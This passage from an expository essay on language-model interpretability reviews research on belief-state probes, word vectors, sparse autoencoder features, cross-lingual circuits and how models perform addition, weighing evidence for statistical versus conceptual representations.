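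A probe with 64 numbers to work with might produce such a picture by itself, so the team ran several controls. When they assigned the belief states to the wrong inputs, the probe put every point near the center of the triangle. A probe fitted to 20% of the inputs also worked on the other 80%. The fractal emerged gradually during training and sharpened as the loss fell.

In Mess3, however, different belief states always give different next-token probabilities, so the network might have represented only its next prediction. The Random-Random-XOR process rules this out. It emits two random bits, followed by a 0 if they are the same and a 1 if they differ. No token is correlated with any other single token, so counts of pairs don't help predict the next one. Suppose a predictor knows where each group of three begins and has just seen the first bit. Whether that bit was 0 or 1, the next token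 is equally likely to be 0 or 1. But the third bit will match the second if the first was 0, and differ from it if the first was 1. The two possible first bits therefore lead to different belief states with the same next-token prediction.

The process has 36 belief states. Shai and colleagues measured the distance between the representations of every pair. These distances closely matched the distances between the true belief states (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match) and matched the distances between next-token predictions much less closely (R² = 0.31). The probe had been fitted to belief states, which probably biased the comparison in their favor. Still, if the activations had contained only next-token predictions, no probe could have separated belief states that give the same prediction.

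The probe needed the activations of all four layers together because no single layer held the full set of belief states. The last layer held them particularly poorly. This makes sense because the last layer only has to supply the next prediction, and distinctions that matter for later predictions can remain in earlier layers.

### What a probe can't show

A probe can show that activations contain information without showing that training put it there. In *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, Abdullah X (2026) trained small transformers on sources with four hidden states and fitted probes to their belief states. The probes accounted for 78% to 93% of the variation, but probes on transformers with random, untrained weights did about as well, and so did a simple record of the last four tokens. Belief states in these sources depend mostly on recent tokens, and even random weights preserve a good deal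 of information about them. The fractal is harder to explain this way, since it became sharper with training.

A probe also can't show whether the network uses the information. Vilhelmsson Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, tested this on the Mess3 network that Shai's team had trained. They changed the activations so that a probe would read a different belief state, and checked whether the network's next-token probabilities changed as Bayes' rule requires. An ordinary linear probe read the belief states almost perfectly, but changing the activations along its directions had practically no effect on the output.

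The fault lay in the fitting method. In ordinary regression, each independent direction in the activations gets a weight of

covariance with the belief state / variance of the direction

so a direction that hardly varies can get an enormous weight even if it is only faintly related to the belief state. With a covariance of 0.001 and a variance of 0.00001, for example, the weight is 100. In the Mess3 network, a single direction with almost no variance made up over 90% of the probe's squared weight. Ridge regression adds a constant to the denominator. If the constant is 0.01, the weight in the example falls to about 0.1.

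The team fitted ridge probes with different constants and picked the probe that steered best. Its readings were less accurate than the ordinary probe's, but changes along its directions moved the output mostly as Bayes' rule predicts. So the experiment undermines the original probe as evidence, but the network does seem to use something close to a belief state, as Shai's team had concluded.

How a transformer could calculate one is not obvious, because the update rule goes through the tokens in order, while attention processes them all at once. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, examined transformers with a single layer that had learned Mess3. They found that attention treats each earlier token as separate evidence about the current state, with an influence that fades exponentially with distance,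 and adds it all up:

prior + Σ (belief given only this token − prior)

For the sequence A, B in the example above, this formula gives 0.51, 0.63 and −0.14. These add up to 1, but one is negative, so they can't be probabilities. The correct values are 0.355, 0.593 and 0.052. The activations after attention formed a fractal of the wrong shape, as the formula predicts. The rest of the layer then transformed it into nearly the correct one. The network therefore computes nearly the right belief states, but in a different way from the textbook rule.

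### When the best statistic is an algorithm's output

A belief state is a statistic in the ordinary sense, because anyone who knows the source can calculate it from the tokens, but calculating it requires running an algorithm. Training a system to predict rewards it for learning the best statistic for prediction, which may be a simple count or the output of a long computation, depending on the source. People who call a network "statistical" and people who say it "computes" may therefore be describing the same thing, though they can sensibly disagree about which statistic it has learned.

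In *Algorithmic Statistics* (2001), Péter Gács, John Tromp and Paul Vitányi took this idea further by applying it to a single sequence, with no assumption about how the sequence arose. They split its description into two parts. One is a program that captures the regularities, by specifying a set *S* of sequences that share them. The other is the number of bits needed to pick out the actual sequence *x* from this set. The program is a sufficient statistic if the two parts together are about as short as the shortest possible description of *x*:

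K(*S*) + log₂|*S*| ≈ K(*x*)

Here K is the length of the shortest program that produces something, and |*S*| is the number of sequences in the set.

A sequence of 3,000 tokens from the even process involves only about 2,000 coin tosses, because the source tosses its coin only in the even state, where it spends two thirds of its time. Those tosses determine the whole sequence, so one can store about 2,000 bits and a short program containing the two-state rule instead of 3,000 bits. The program describes the structure in the data, and the stored bits record the tosses, which are unpredictable noise.

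This definition ignores how long the program takes to run, and no method can find the shortest program in every case. It also classifies the output of a pseudorandom number generator as almost pure structure, because a short program and a starting number reproduce it exactly. But the numbers are noise to a learner that can't work out the rule in a reasonable time.

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) deals with this by allowing only programs that finish within a time limit. *Compositional Objectives* (2026) gives the quantity that the best program minimizes as

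length of the program in bits + expected value of −log₂ *p*(data)

where *p* is the probability that the program assigns to the data. The second term is the loss that language models minimize in pretraining, counted in bits and added up over all the tokens. For the best program, it measures the noise, and the program's length, called "epiplexity", measures the structure that is visible with the available computing power. Fair coin tosses contain a great deal of noise and hardly any epiplexity, since "all sequences are equally likely" is a very short program. A learner that is too slow to exploit a pseudorandom generator would have to describe its output in the same way, while a faster one might find structure there.

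Sutskever's point about compression fits this account. If a short program explains a large part of the data, the best compression includes that program. But language model training directly reduces only the second term, and it is not guaranteed to find the shortest program.

### Where Sutskever's argument fails

Suppose one machine tosses a coin and prints the result, and another tosses two coins and prints 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. Both print fair random bits, so even a perfect predictor couldn't tell from the output which machine produced it. More generally, Shai and colleagues point out that infinitely many sources with hidden states can generate exactly the same distribution of tokens. They expect a network to learn the smallest set of distinctions that matters for future tokens. A perfect predictor has to capture whatever in the world affects the text, which is probably a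 great deal, but it needn't represent the rest, or represent anything in the form it actually takes.

Real networks also predict imperfectly. In the even process, a predictor that uses only the last ten tokens comes within 0.008 bits of the optimum, so a system can predict extremely well without having found the rule. Marzen and Crutchfield trained several kinds of predictor, including recurrent networks, on short sequences from a large collection of sources with up to four hidden states. On average, their accuracy was about 5% below the optimum. A recurrent network with a single unit could in principle have predicted the even process as well as possible, but the trained networks fell slightly short of that. Another method, which searches explicitly for hidden states, finds the right source almost every time with much less data. The networks were small ones from 2019, and each learned from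 only 2,500 tokens, so the figures don't carry over to current models. But the results do show that a network may learn a worse statistic even when it could represent the best one.

Networks may even learn a simpler representation before a more accurate one. In *Transformers Learn Factored Representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) combined five hidden processes into one stream of tokens. Tracking every combination of their states would take 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions in the activations, while tracking each process separately takes only 10. When the processes were independent, both methods would predict equally well, and the network used about 10 dimensions. When the processes depended on one another, the network still learned the separate version first, although it predicted less well, and only gradually added dimensions. This mildly supports the idea that large models have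 belief states, even though a full belief state for natural language would need far more dimensions than any network has. However, such models would have to rely on approximations.

In *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026) looked for belief states in ordinary language models. They gave 12 open models, with up to 8 billion weights, long sequences from sources with four hidden states. The models had no special training for this, but their predictions usually approached the optimum as the sequences got longer. In Qwen-3-1.7B, a probe could read the correct belief state. For a source with three states, it also found a noisy version of the fractal.

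The researchers then copied activations from one sequence into another to test whether the predictions would change to match. For a source whose hidden state was hard to infer, copying activations in Qwen's earliest layers had no effect, although the belief state was already readable there. In another model, OLMo-2-1B, copying failed in every layer they tested. Dai and colleagues conclude that language models don't carry out optimal inference. They think the models instead predict from a limited number of recent tokens, using weights adjusted to the sequence in the prompt, even when a longer memory would give a lower loss. This method is more flexible than a table of counts, but much closer to one than Bayesian updating is. The evidence is not decisive, because changing the belief state in Qwen's later layers did steer the predictions. Still, it suggests that a system can predict almost optimally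 without using the optimal method.

In the same interview, Sutskever made the bolder suggestion that a good enough network could extrapolate from the data of ordinary people to predict what a person far more able than anyone alive would do. The theory of optimal prediction doesn't support this, because it covers only sequences from the source that produced the training data. Two systems that predict all of those equally well may disagree about everything else. The parity networks, for example, were nearly perfect on sequences like those they had trained on, but failed when the number of 1s was unusual.

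## Are the features inside language models concepts?

Hinton's list of features for "cat" includes being animate and being hairy, which sound like concepts. But a pattern of activation can respond to text about cats without being a concept of a cat. For example, it might respond only to the token "cat", or to any passage that contains "purr" and "litter".

A learned pattern deserves to be called conceptual if it does three things. It holds across different wordings, and ideally across languages. It combines with other patterns, so a system with patterns for "small" and "opposite" can work out the opposite of small. It plays a causal role in inference, so changing the pattern changes the system's conclusions in a sensible way. These conditions require less than human-like understanding, and they don't depend on how the system learned the pattern.

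### Prototypes, inferences and reference

In the 1970s the psychologist Eleanor Rosch collected evidence that human concepts don't work like definitions, although people who contrast concepts with statistics often assume they do. For example, people consider a robin a better example of a bird than a penguin, even though both fit the definition equally well. Prototype theories explain this by treating a concept as a summary of its typical members. Suppose that 95% of the birds someone has seen can fly, 80% are small and 70% sing. If each property counts in proportion to how common it is, a robin scores 0.95 + 0.80 + 0.70 = 2.45, while a penguin scores 0.

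According to prototype theory, the human concept of a bird is itself a statistical summary, so a network's feature for birds could be a statistical summary and still be a concept. But prototype theories have well-known trouble explaining how concepts combine. For example, a goldfish is a typical pet fish, but it is neither a typical pet nor a typical fish.

Inferential-role theories hold that a word gets its meaning from its relations to other words. Someone who knows what "car" means can infer from "she bought a car" that she bought a vehicle. According to Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill hold that language models acquire this kind of meaning but not reference, the link between words and things in the world. They point out that many meaningful terms "have no discernible referent at all". Text is full of relations among words, so on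 their view a system could learn a good deal of meaning from text alone.

In *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025) use a diagram to compare how people and language models arrive at claims about the world. People can draw on experience as well as text, but a model has only text, to which other people have already given meaning. Floridi, Jia and Tohmé conclude that language models get around the problem of connecting symbols to things rather than solve it. They are right about where the model's information comes from, but their argument is mainly about whether a model's word "snow" refers to snow independently of its users. Even if it doesn't, a feature for snow could still support the right inferences about slippery roads and cold feet.

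Søgaard thinks that language models also achieve a weak form of reference. When the words of two languages are represented as points in space, the two sets of points have such similar shapes that programs have matched words between the languages without a dictionary. This reference is weak because it links one representation to another, not to the world. Søgaard also mentions a problem for every claim about features. A network that has learned to distinguish verbs from nouns may look very much like one that distinguishes processes from things, so a convincing label is not enough to make a feature conceptual.

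### Word vectors from counts

The strongest case for calling features statistical began with word2vec, a program from 2013 that learns a vector for every word. Its vectors became famous for solving analogies by arithmetic. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result close to the vector for "queen". This looked like a grasp of royalty and gender, although nobody had trained the program on analogies.

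In 2014 Levy and Goldberg, in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, showed what the program was computing. Word2vec learns to distinguish real pairs of neighboring words from random pairs. It takes the dot product of the two words' vectors (it multiplies them entry by entry and adds up the results) and converts this into a probability that the pair is real:

P(real) = 1 / (1 + e^(−dot product))

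Suppose a text yields a million pairs of neighboring words, with "ski" in 1,000 of them as the first word and "December" in 2,000 as the second. If the words had nothing to do with each other, one would expect 1,000 × 2,000 / 1,000,000 = 2 pairs of "ski" and "December". Say there are 8. If the program generates one random pair for every real one, its training data contain about 8 real and 2 random pairs of these two words, so the best probability is 8/10. The dot product that gives this probability is ln(8/2), or 1.39. With *k* random pairs for every real one, the general result is

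dot product = log [P(both words) / (P(first) × P(second))] − log *k*

The first term is the pointwise mutual information of the two words, which measures how much more often they occur together than chance would predict. So with long enough vectors, word2vec stores only a table of counts in another form.

Real word vectors are too short for that. Levy and Goldberg used vectors of at most 1,000 numbers, but their Wikipedia text had a vocabulary of 189,533 words, which makes a table of about 36 billion entries. The program has to compress the table. *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models* (Karkada, Simon and colleagues, 2025) explains how a slightly simplified version of word2vec does this. The vectors keep the strongest patterns in the table, known as its top eigenvectors, which training picks up one at a time, from strongest to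 weakest. On Wikipedia, each of the top patterns corresponded to a recognizable topic. One can calculate the final vectors from the counts and a few training settings, without any training.

### Why the months form a circle

Large language models represent the months of the year as points on a circle, which looks like knowledge of the calendar. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) derives the circle from counts of how often words occur together. In Wikipedia, how often two months occur together depends mainly on the time between them, so January and March are about as closely associated as June and August.

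A simplified example with four seasons shows why this leads to a circle. Suppose the association is 1 between a season and itself, 0 between neighboring seasons, and −1 between opposite ones. The vectors need to have these numbers as their dot products, and the following do:

- spring (1, 0)
- summer (0, 1)
- autumn (−1, 0)
- winter (0, −1)

These points lie on a circle in the right order, and every other solution is the same circle turned or flipped.

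The actual association between months falls off roughly exponentially as they get further apart. One can write such a curve as a sum of waves, the first of which goes through one cycle per year, the second two, and so on. The share of wave number *n* is proportional to

1 / (1 + π²σ²*n*²)

where σ measures how slowly the association fades, in units of half a year. With σ = 1, the first wave is about 3.7 times as strong as the second. The circle therefore dominates, and the weaker waves bend it slightly. The same mathematics predicts a curved line for historical years, which have no cycle, and a curved sheet for places on a map. The predictions fit both word vectors and the activations of a large language model. A related account in *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) treats concepts as the main components of the training data's statistics, this time in simplified models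 that predict the next token.

Karkada and her or his colleagues' most interesting experiment removed the very counts that seemed to explain the circle.

 They set every association between two months to zero in a table for 25,000 words and calculated vectors of 1,000 numbers from the rest. The months still formed a circle in the correct order. (The researchers left out "May", which is also a verb.)

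Other words still carried the information. "Ski" occurs more often with "December" than with "August", "beach" does the reverse, and thousands of other words also carry traces of the time of year. Only 144 entries were deleted, and such a deletion matters less the more seasonal words there are. A handful of strongly seasonal words was enough to restore the order of the months, whereas the number words from "one" to "seventeen" didn't help.

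This result supports both sides. It shows that a calendar-like structure can come just from which words occur near each other. But Karkada and colleagues attribute these co-occurrences to a hidden variable, the time of year, which influences a large part of the vocabulary. The vectors recover this variable well enough to place months whose direct associations are missing, so they are more than a record of co-occurrences.

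Explaining where a representation came from doesn't explain what it is. Nanda's transformer learned its addition procedure from a list of sums, and children presumably learn about winter partly because snow, coats and the word "winter" tend to occur together. But the circle alone isn't enough to establish a concept. Word2vec also has the circle, though it is only a list of vectors and has no process that infers anything from them.

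A language model also uses context to tell a word's meanings apart, which the theory doesn't cover. When a prompt made clear that "May" meant the month, the months' activations became increasingly circular from layer to layer. Word2vec has a single vector for both meanings of "May".

### Titus's criterion

In *Does ChatGPT have semantic understanding?*, the philosopher Lisa Titus (2024) argues that a system understands meaning only if the meanings of its internal states help to causally explain its behavior. She thinks language models probably fail this test. On her account, word placement correlates with meaning because people use words meaningfully, and the models exploit this correlation without being sensitive to the meaning. Such a model treats "The policeman found the suspect" and "The man found the suspect" as similar because "policeman" and "man" can occupy the same position.

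Part of Titus's case rests on the training objective, which is fairly weak support because different mechanisms could meet the same objective. But she treats the question as an experimental one. She calls it promising to intervene on a network's internal states and observe the effects, although the interventions she discussed, on an older model called BERT, hadn't convinced her. Researchers have since done many more experiments of this kind.

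### How sparse autoencoders find features

To intervene on a feature, one first has to find it, and individual units are a poor guide because most respond to several unrelated things. Suppose a layer with two units has to represent three features. It can assign them three directions 120° apart:

(1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87)

If only one feature is active, the two activations show which one it is, even though the first unit responds to all three. If all three are equally active, they cancel out. The arrangement therefore works only if few features are active at once. Such sparsity is plausible for language, because any one sentence is about very few of the things one could write about.

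A sparse autoencoder is a small network meant to undo this packing. It converts a layer's activations into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and then reconstructs the activations from the list. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) used lists 64 times as long as the activations, with 32 nonzero entries at a time. So few entries can reconstruct the activations accurately only if each one captures something that recurs in the data. Researchers treat these entries as features. They collect the passages in which a feature is most active, ask a language model to describe what the passages have in common, and check whether the description predicts where else the feature is active.

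### The opposite of "small" in three languages

In 2025 Anthropic published a set of case studies in its Transformer Circuits Thread, using a relative of the sparse autoencoder to trace how features influence one another across layers. In one, Claude 3.5 Haiku had to give the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The model used much the same features each time. Some responded to smallness and others to the request for an opposite, and together they activated features for largeness. Separate features tracked the language and determined whether the answer was "large", "grand" or "大". Of 27 features in the parts of the computation that appeared to be shared, 20 were active for all three prompts, but only 10 of those were among the most influential in every language.

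The researchers then replaced one part at a time:

- They suppressed the features for opposites and inserted features for synonyms, taken from an English prompt. The model gave a synonym of "small" in the language of each prompt.
- They replaced the features for smallness with features for heat, also from an English prompt. The model gave the opposite of "hot" in each language.
- They replaced the features for the language of the prompt, and the same answer came out in a different language.

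This is good evidence for all three marks of a concept. The features work across languages, they combine with different other features, and changing them changes the answer in the way we would expect from their labels. Simple co-occurrence does not explain the switch from opposites to synonyms well, because "large" and "little" both often appear near "small".

The evidence has weak points. The experiment made the synonym features six times as strong as in an ordinary prompt, and the effect appeared only at about four times. Features that strong may put the network into a state it never reaches by itself. Part of the circuit also runs through attention, which the method can't trace. And the shared features often promote English words more directly than words in other languages.

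To see how common shared features are, the researchers compared paragraphs with their translations. They measured the overlap by dividing the number of features active in both versions by the number active in either. If one version activates features 1, 2, 3 and 4 and the other activates 3, 4 and 5, the overlap is 2/5. The overlap was greatest in the middle layers and was larger for translations than for unrelated paragraphs. In a summary for general readers, Anthropic reported that the shared circuitry increases with model size.

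*Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) provides evidence on whether the shared features are just English features, with other languages converted into English internally. It compares models trained on different proportions of English. All of them developed a shared space in the middle layers, however dominant English was. Here too, interventions could suppress one language and substitute another. Performance was worse in languages other than English partly because of weak features in the late layers, which turn the shared representation back into words.

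Another of Anthropic's case studies concerns inference more directly. The prompt described a pregnant patient with high blood pressure, pain and abnormal liver values, and Claude suggested asking about visual disturbances. Features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, were active although the prompt never mentioned it. When the researchers suppressed these features, Claude's top suggestion changed to asking about decreased appetite, which fits a gallbladder problem instead. This is a single textbook case, and a chain of learned associations between symptoms and diseases might behave the same way. But the chain includes an intermediate state that stands for the disease and affects the conclusion, as Titus's criterion requires.

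### Features in random networks

Sparse autoencoders can also make features look more meaningful than they are. Heap and colleagues applied them to Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and to copies with random weights, which had learned nothing. The descriptions of the random copies' features often scored about as well as those for the trained models, especially in the larger ones. The scores fell to around chance only in a control test, in which the researchers kept the trained weights but gave each token a new random vector every time it occurred.

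A network with random weights preserves some of the structure of its input. If "serendipity" always enters the network as the same vector, some direction in a later layer will respond to that word and little else, and "the word serendipity" will accurately describe that direction. A high score for such a description can therefore reflect the text rather than anything the network has learned.

This is a serious problem for anyone who takes a list of readable features as proof that a model has concepts, but it is less serious for the multilingual results. Heap and colleagues found that features in the random networks tended to respond to one or a few tokens in every layer, while features in the trained networks covered a greater variety of tokens in deeper layers. A feature tied to one token can't respond to "small", "petit" and "小" alike. A random network also doesn't produce sensible answers,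 so changing its features can't change an answer in a sensible way.

The features also depend on the autoencoder used to find them. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. For one layer of Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 features per autoencoder, only 30% of the features were the same. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating the features as a useful way to divide up the activations rather than a complete list of what the model "truly" uses. A count such as 20 out of 27 would probably differ with another autoencoder. The interventions matter more than the count because they test whether a group of features does what the researchers think it does.

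### Made-up languages

Researchers can also look for concepts in a model's behavior, by giving it instructions whose correct execution looks nothing like ordinary text. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) did this with rules for made-up languages, which they described in plain English without examples of correct output. They tested GPT-4o, OLMo, Llama and two settings of Qwen, one of which writes out its reasoning first. They counted these as five models, and each produced 50 outputs per rule.

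The first group of rules used pairs of letters that are rare in English. One prompt asked for an ordinary story. Another listed the rare pairs but still asked for ordinary English, and a third presented the same pairs as the building blocks of a new language and asked for a story in it. If models just repeat what is in the prompt, the second and third prompts should have similar effects. The table gives the median share of rare pairs in the stories, after the researchers removed other text from the outputs.

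| Model | Ordinary story | Rare pairs listed only | Rare pairs as a language |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0.2% | 57% |
| OLMo | 0% | 0.6% | 71% |
| Qwen with reasoning | 0% | 2.1% | 63% |

Listing the pairs had a small effect, but telling the models to use them had a very large one. Llama, the only model with no further training after pretraining, hardly used the pairs, and its results for the second and third prompts were statistically indistinguishable.

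The second group of rules asked for an extra, irrelevant verb beside each verb, marked with the ending "-qw". In one version, the extra verb also had to be unrelated in meaning to the first. This goes against a strong tendency in English for neighboring words to be related. In every model, the paired verbs were less similar under the stricter instruction, but the models also marked fewer verbs correctly.

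The translation rules were the hardest. In one, the verb endings "-qw", "-jx" and "-kz" marked past, present and future in the first language, while in the second "-jx" marked past, "-kz" present and "-qw" future. A past-tense verb ending in "-qw" therefore had to end in "-jx" after translation, and copying the ending would make the verb future. The task had about 15 such constraints, and all five models came closer to the correct answer than random strings did.

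In a harder version, the answer consisted mainly of digits and punctuation and shared no characters with the prompt. Qwen with reasoning had a median score of 0.65, where 1 is a perfect match, and produced some exact matches. GPT-4o scored 0.06, and OLMo and Llama scored 0.

Zimmerman and colleagues checked whether the models could have copied the answers. They searched eight large training corpora for 19 strings from the prompts and answers, and found only one of them, in unrelated contexts. They also tried to predict the beginnings of correct translations with Infini-gram, the phrase-counting system described earlier. It succeeded for one of 12 versions of the prompts.

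The successes are hard to explain by surface statistics, because the correct outputs are very improbable as text and make sense only given the instructions. In the researchers' view, statistical learning itself can produce abstractions. But the evidence is uneven. Using listed letter pairs when told to requires following an instruction, but not much of a concept. The translations are more demanding, and the most impressive results on them come from one model that writes out its reasoning. Performance also dropped sharply when familiar letters were absent, which suggests that even successful models rely heavily on familiar forms.

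### Definitions without use

There is also contrary evidence, since models often fail to apply concepts they can define. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Marina Mancoridis and colleagues (2025) argue that exams designed for people can be misleading when given to a machine. A person who correctly explains the ABAB rhyme scheme can nearly always recognize it and complete a poem that uses it, so the explanation is a good sign of understanding. GPT-4o explained the scheme correctly, then completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and identified the error when asked. In tests on literary techniques, game theory and psychological biases, models gave the right definition about 94% of the time, but often failed to classify, write or edit examples of the same concept.

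This is strong evidence against inferring that a model has a concept because it gives a good definition, which may have appeared many times in its training text. It is weaker evidence that the models lack the concept altogether. As Zimmerman and colleagues say about failures in their own tests, we can't tell from an output whether a model has no representation of a rule or has one and fails to use it. GPT-4o recognized its own mistake, which is compatible with the second possibility. Even so, a concept that a model can state and recognize but not reliably apply is a poor one by the standard of causal role, and the models' internal inconsistency isn't just an artifact of the test.

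In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Chen Shani and colleagues (2025) compared models' representations with human categories, using classic psychological data, including Rosch's. The models' word vectors grouped items into broad categories much as people do, with birds near birds and furniture near furniture. They were much worse at reproducing typicality, such as the judgment that a robin is a better example of a bird than a penguin is. The models also compressed information more efficiently than people, whose categories keep details that seem wasteful by that measure but may be useful in new situations.

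One reply is that a vector for an isolated word shows little of what a model can represent in context, as the example of "May" illustrates. Typicality depends on context for people too, since a chicken is an odd example of a bird in a forest but not on a farm. A system could also have concepts that differ from human ones. But the result counts against the stronger claim that language models have acquired our concepts just from training on our words. On a prototype theory, typicality is central to what a concept is, and the word vectors captured it least well.

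## Do language models carry out procedures or apply many separate rules of thumb?

A model that has a feature for a concept may still use it crudely. It might follow a procedure that treats every case alike, or it might rely on many heuristics that each work for a limited range of inputs. To work out 226 − 68, one system could subtract digit by digit and borrow. Another could combine a rule that favors answers between 150 and 180, a rule that favors even numbers, and others, so that 158 gets the most support. The two systems may give identical answers, so researchers have to examine their internal computations to tell them apart.

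### Induction heads

One of the simplest and best understood procedures in language models is continuing a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. If a text mentions "Michael Jordan" and later "Michael", a model will often predict "Jordan". Frequency counts could explain this, because the name is common, but they could not explain why models can also continue a repeated sequence of random tokens.

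Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, describe the circuit behind this ability, which Elhage and colleagues found in a two-layer transformer in 2021. A circuit is a group of network parts that do one job together. This one consists of two attention heads, components that carry information from earlier positions to later ones. Each head computes a query at the current position, which specifies what to look for, and a key at every earlier position, which specifies what is there. Where the two match, the head copies information across. Suppose a text contains the made-up words "florp dask" and, much later, a second "florp":

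1. At "dask", an early head looks one position back, finds "florp", and adds a mark to the vector at "dask" that means "comes after florp".
2. At the second "florp", a later head, called the induction head, looks for a position with that mark and finds "dask".
3. The induction head copies "dask" to the current position, which raises its score as the next token.

"Florp dask" may never have occurred in the training data. The weights only need to store a way to find whatever followed the current token the last time it appeared, not anything about this particular pair. The same two heads work for every pair of tokens, whereas a full table of pairs would need billions of entries.

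An induction head arguably does count, though in the prompt instead of the training data. It predicts "dask" after "florp" because "dask" followed "florp" earlier, just as a small n-gram model built from the prompt would. But it learned this method in training and applies it to data from the prompt. The method can also fail, since a text about Michael Jordan may later mention Michael Jackson. Induction heads are therefore both general procedures and rules of thumb. Beckmann and Queloz add that the evidence for their importance in large models is mainly behavioral.

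### From Dallas to Austin

Intervening on a network tests a proposed mechanism more strongly than observing the network's behavior does. Researchers propose a mechanism, predict what would happen if one part of it changed, and then change that part inside the network.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and the model answered "Austin". It might have memorized a direct link between such phrases and the answer, or it might have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas. Replacing Texas with California partway through the model's computation should produce "Sacramento" only if the model used the second mechanism.

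The researchers found features for Texas, although the prompt doesn't name the state. When they suppressed these and activated the California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". Suppressing the features for Dallas weakened those for Texas but hardly affected a separate group that prepares the model to name a capital. The model then named other state capitals. When the researchers suppressed that group, the model gave answers that weren't capitals. They had labeled and grouped the features before measuring these effects, so they could not adjust the labels to fit the results.

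This is good evidence for the two-step mechanism, though Lindsey and colleagues also found a shortcut operating alongside it. They report that their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases come from those successes. The example shows that a language model can reason in two steps without writing them down, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

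Ablation and patching are two other common interventions. Ablation sets some activations to zero or to their average to test whether the output depends on them. Patching copies activations from one prompt into another. For example, the activations at "36" in "36 + 59 =" could be copied into the same place in "12 + 59 =". If the answer changed from 71 to 95, that would show that those activations carry the first number. A careful test also includes a control, such as a random change of the same size, because any large enough disturbance will alter the output.

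### Three accounts of addition

Researchers have used these methods to develop three accounts of how language models add. All of them concern answers given immediately, without written working.

| Account | Models | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| Rough size and last digit | Claude 3.5 Haiku | How features influence one another in particular sums |
| Rotation around circles | GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama 3.1 8B | How well a mathematical curve can replace the activations for a number |
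| A bag of heuristics | GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama 3 8B and 70B | Which inputs activate each important unit, and how much accuracy falls without it |

Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude adds 36 and 59 using parallel paths. One path computes an approximate sum, near 92. Another uses only the last digits, and a feature for "6 plus 9" indicates that the sum ends in 5. Together they give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92. When the researchers asked Claude how it had got the answer, it described carrying the one, as taught in school. It had apparently learned to explain addition from people's explanations, but had learned to add in some other way.

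The "6 plus 9" feature is an entry in a memorized table of one-digit sums, much like the one most people know. But the model uses it in surprisingly varied contexts. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the feature helped predict the year 1995, because the journal's volumes count from 1959 and 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for "9 plus 9", the predicted year became 1998. A memorized citation could explain the first prediction, but not why replacing the arithmetic feature would change the last digit to match the new sum.

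Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, argue that models represent a number *a* by its size and its position on four circles:

*a*, and cos(2π*a*/*T*) and sin(2π*a*/*T*) for *T* = 2, 5, 10 and 100

A line combined with a circle makes a helix, so they call this representation a generalized helix. On the circle with *T* = 10, which tracks the last digit, 36 is at 216° and 59 is at 324°. These angles add up to 540°, which is 180° after subtracting a full turn, the angle for 5. On the circle with *T* = 100, the angles are 129.6° and 212.4°, which add up to 342°, the angle for 95. The small transformer had learned broadly the same method for modular addition.

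To test the idea, Kantamneni and Tegmark patched the calculated helix for a number into GPT-J in place of the number's real activations, and measured how much this raised the correct answer's score before the model converted scores into probabilities. The real activations raised it by 8.34, the helix by 7.21, and a curve made from powers of *a* by 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in scrambled order had no such effect. These results are strong evidence that GPT-J represents the numbers with something like a helix, but weaker evidence for rotation, because the researchers could not isolate the step that turns the helices for *a* and *b* into the one for *a* + *b*.

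In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues looked at individual units. They first searched for the parts of each model that matter for addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. In Llama 3 8B, about 200 units per layer in the second half of the network, or 1.5%, were enough for nearly all of its performance on these tasks. The team could match 91% of these units to a simple rule, such as "the first number is even" or "the result lies in this range". One unit, for instance, was active in subtractions with results between 150 and 180, such as 226 − 68.

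Removing all the units for one rule reduced accuracy on the problems it covered by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and reduced it less on other problems. Several rules support each answer, so accuracy didn't fall to zero. The problems the model got wrong had more applicable rules on average than those it got right, although the team had expected it to fail where it had too few. But the rules for the problems it got wrong gave the correct answer slightly less support. Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models use "neither robust algorithms nor memorization".

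The accounts conflict less than their titles suggest. Two of the studies examine GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, and many of the rules correspond to positions on the helix. "The result ends in 5" is a position on the circle with *T* = 10, and "the result is even" is a position on the one with *T* = 2. Claude's two paths combine a range rule with a last-digit rule. Nikankin and colleagues accept that wave-like features matter but consider them one part of a more complex mechanism. Kantamneni and Tegmark allow that rotation may be one of several methods the models use.

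Whether a single operation produces the answer is still in dispute. When adding numbers from 0 to 99, GPT-J was right 80.5% of the time, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama 3.1 8B 98%. The mistakes are some evidence against an exact procedure, but an exact procedure running on noisy activations would also make mistakes.

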